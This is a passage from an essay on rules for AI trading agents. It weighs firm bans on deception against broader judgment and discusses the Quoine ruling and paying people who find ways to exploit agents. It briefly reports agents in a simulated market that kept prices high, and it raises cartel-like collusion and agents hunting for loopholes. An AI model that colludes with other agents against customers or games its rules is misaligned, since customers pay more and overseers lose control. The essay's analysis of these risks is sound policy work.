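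A list of banned conduct will always miss new tricks, just as a Go program trained against known attacks remained vulnerable to new ones. For this reason, Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate a model's judgment, but it accepts that firm rules make violations easier to identify and are useful where their absence would invite manipulation. A sensible approach would combine firm rules against a few well-defined deceptions with broader guidance for everything else. The guidance would be harder to enforce, but it would discourage an agent from looking for loopholes in the rules.

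A rule against exploiting counterparts can also harm outsiders. Sellers that stop taking advantage of each other may keep prices high, as the agents in Anthropic's simulated market did. The contracts that worked well in *CoopEval* would also work for a cartel, whose members could promise to compensate each other for any undercutting. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this risk in that paper.

Under Heath's approach, competitors are allowed to hurt each other because their customers benefit. This suggests that a rule shouldn't protect a seller from losing business to a cheaper one. Competitors would still have a duty not to deceive each other, because customers gain little when one seller lies to another.

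### Protecting agents that need repair

Rules can also keep bad software in use, because owners have less reason to fix a faulty program if a court cancels every trade that results from it. The majority's decision in *Quoine* left the exchange to bear the loss from its own mistake, which gives other exchanges a strong reason to test their systems. But if Lord Mance's dissent had prevailed, traders would have had less reason to set extreme prices in the hope that someone else's system would fail.

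Both effects matter, but they apply to different kinds of exploitation. Victims usually learn more from being outplayed than from being deceived, so a rule that bans deception but lets losses from being outplayed stand is easier to justify.

Even a small loss can be informative. Software companies already pay outsiders to report security flaws, and a developer could similarly pay people who find a way to exploit its agents. A marketplace could also cancel trades at absurd prices but charge the faulty agent's owner a fee. This would give the owner a reason to repair the agent without giving the other trader 250 times the market price.
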